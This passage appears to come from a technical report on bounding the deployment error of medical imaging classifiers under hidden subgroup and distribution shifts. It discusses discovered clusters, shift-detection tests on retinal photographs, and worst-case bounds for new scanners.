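Judging by its confidence interval, the worst discovered group contained roughly 1,000 images, or about 5% of the test set. If its share rose to 20% and nothing else changed, the overall error would rise from 12.8% to about 17%. The table's bound for the same change is much higher, at 26.6%, because it covers the case where the network gets every image in the group wrong.

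An error close to 100% can occur in practice. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, used the same clustering method on photographs of skin lesions. In one group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions, the classifier was right only 5% of the time. With so few malignant lesions, nearly all the mistakes must have been false alarms.

The clustering method doesn't use labels, so a hospital can count the discovered groups in its own images. The groups would then be useful for reweighting if the error in each one stayed the same.

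### Why discovered groups need validation

The network's predictions helped to define the groups. In the worst group, it flagged almost every image as showing an enlarged heart, with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 2%. About 61% of them did, so the 39% error is mostly false alarms. This error depends on how common enlarged hearts are among the hospital's patients.

Suppose enlarged hearts become rarer, so that the overall disease rate falls from about 13% to 7%, but enlarged and normal hearts each look the same as before. In the worst discovered group, the disease rate would fall from 61% to about 44%, and the error would rise from 39% to about 56%. Reweighting with the old error of 39% would underestimate the deployment error in this group.

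Bissoto and colleagues (2025) found that increasing the weight the algorithm gives to the predictions first widened the gaps in accuracy between groups and then made the groups less coherent. They chose a weight just before coherence dropped sharply, so large gaps are partly the result of a setting chosen to reveal them.

The groups also depend on which network describes the images. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical images, the lowest accuracy was again 0.61, but the groups had different characteristics. Four were now linked to lung diseases, up from none. Some groups have no known explanation. Two groups with similar recorded characteristics differed by 6 points in accuracy, and another such pair differed by 24 points in sensitivity. If nobody knows what the images in a group have in common, it is hard to argue that the group's error will stay the same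 at another hospital.

To check that the method can find real groups, the researchers added artificial vertical lines and hospital tags to X-rays. Both marks were more common on images with an enlarged heart, so the network learned to rely on them. The clustering separated the four combinations of marks without labels for them. When the researchers grouped the images by only one of the marks, they missed much of the gap in accuracy. The marks strongly affected the network, so this test is weak evidence that the method can find groups with subtler differences.

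The researchers also used the discovered groups in training. The second-worst group contained many images with pacemakers, so they trained the network to do better on that group. On 200 test images with separate pacemaker annotations, balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. With so few images, the gain could be due to chance.

Discovered groups can't always replace recorded ones. *Fairness Beyond Demographics* (Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a recorded group's loss is no higher than the worst cluster's loss if the group consists of whole clusters. The paper's own data are far from meeting this condition. In seven clusters of skin-lesion images, the share of male patients ranged from 39% to 70%, so neither men nor women consisted of whole clusters.

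If men and women are mixed within clusters, the error for one sex can exceed the ceiling. Suppose two clusters are each half male and half female, and the classifier errs on 10% of the cases in each, always on women. The worst cluster's error is 10%, but the error for women is 20%. Training on clusters still helped in the experiments of Masroor and colleagues, where the best training method raised the average of the lowest AUROC among recorded groups from 0.851 to 0.869. This gain doesn't follow from the proof, because the proof's condition did not hold.

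Before using discovered groups in a bound, a developer should finalize the clustering and measure the error in each group on fresh labelled images. An upper limit on each group's error then accounts for sampling error. The developer also needs labelled images from other hospitals or later years to check whether each group's error stays the same. If it doesn't, combining the clusters with recorded groups such as age bands may help, though each combination will contain fewer images.

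### Detecting a change in the hidden mix

Without identifying any groups, a hospital can also test whether its images differ from the source images. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) provided early evidence that this works for changes in the patient mix. The study used 130,486 retinal photographs from 31,805 patients and a network that grades diabetic retinopathy. The network's sensitivity for disease that needs a referral ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups, although the lowest figure came from only 261 images.

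To simulate a shift, the researchers restricted the deployment data to one group, such as patients with other eye diseases. They used the records only to create the shift, and ran the tests on the images alone. The best test trains a second network to tell source images from deployment images. If that network does better than chance on new images, the two sets must differ. The researchers set the false-alarm rate at 5%.

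The table shows how many images this test needed. The training images are those used to train the second network, and another 500 images were used to test for a shift.

| Deployment images come only from | Training images | Shifts detected |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with other eye diseases | 500 | 100% |
| The lowest quality level in the source data | 500 | 100% |
| Latin American patients, the majority in the source data | 2,000 | Nearly 100% |
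| Women | 30,000 | 79% |

The test needs fewer images when the groups look different. Human experts can't tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, and the network needed 30,000 images to detect a change in the mix of sexes fairly reliably. These changes were also extreme, with one group replacing the whole mix. When the researchers only made low-quality images more common, the test detected the change less often.

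Detecting a shift doesn't bound the error, because a detectable shift can be harmless and a harmful one can go undetected. The network was almost equally accurate for men and women, so a shift to women alone would hardly have changed its overall accuracy. A shift to patients with other eye diseases lowered the accuracy of the referral decision from 94% to 90% but raised the sensitivity from 66% to 82%. The test can't show whether such a shift will improve or worsen a given measure. Koch and colleagues also say that detecting shifts is not enough to monitor performance.

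A successful test shows that the two distributions of images are at least a certain distance apart. If the second network labels 80% of deployment images and 30% of source images as "deployment", the total variation distance between the distributions is at least 0.50, apart from sampling error. But bounding the error requires an upper limit on this distance, and even that limit would not cover changes in the labels. An alarm is still useful because the hospital can use it to decide when to investigate and collect labels.

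### Groups absent from the source data

For a group with no source cases, the only safe assumption is again an error of 100%. If the group makes up a share q of the deployment cases and the error on the others is e, then

deployment error ≤ (1 − q) e + q.

Suppose a new scanner supplies 10% of a hospital's images, and the error on the rest is still 12.8%. The overall error is then at most 0.90 × 12.8% + 10%, or about 21.5%. The same limit applies to a hidden group whose share rises from zero to 10%. If 80% of the images from the other scanners come from patients over 60, the error across all images from those scanners is 14.6%, and the overall bound is 23.1%.

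The hospital knows which images came from the new scanner, so it can measure their share. If the new group is also hidden, such as patients with a new type of implant, the hospital has to assume a maximum share. Koch and colleagues found that a change was easy to detect when all the new images were of a kind absent from the source data. For photographs too poor to interpret, the test needed only 100 training images and about 50 test images. But nobody could grade the disease in these photographs, so the network's error on them remained unknown.

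Labeling a small number of images from a new scanner can lower the bound considerably. If radiologists label 100 randomly chosen images from it and the network gets ten wrong, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 22.2% on its error at 95% confidence. If we treat the 12.8% for the other images as exact, the overall bound falls from 21.5% to 13.7%. Until the hospital has these labels, it can send the new scanner's images to radiologists and use the network only for the others.
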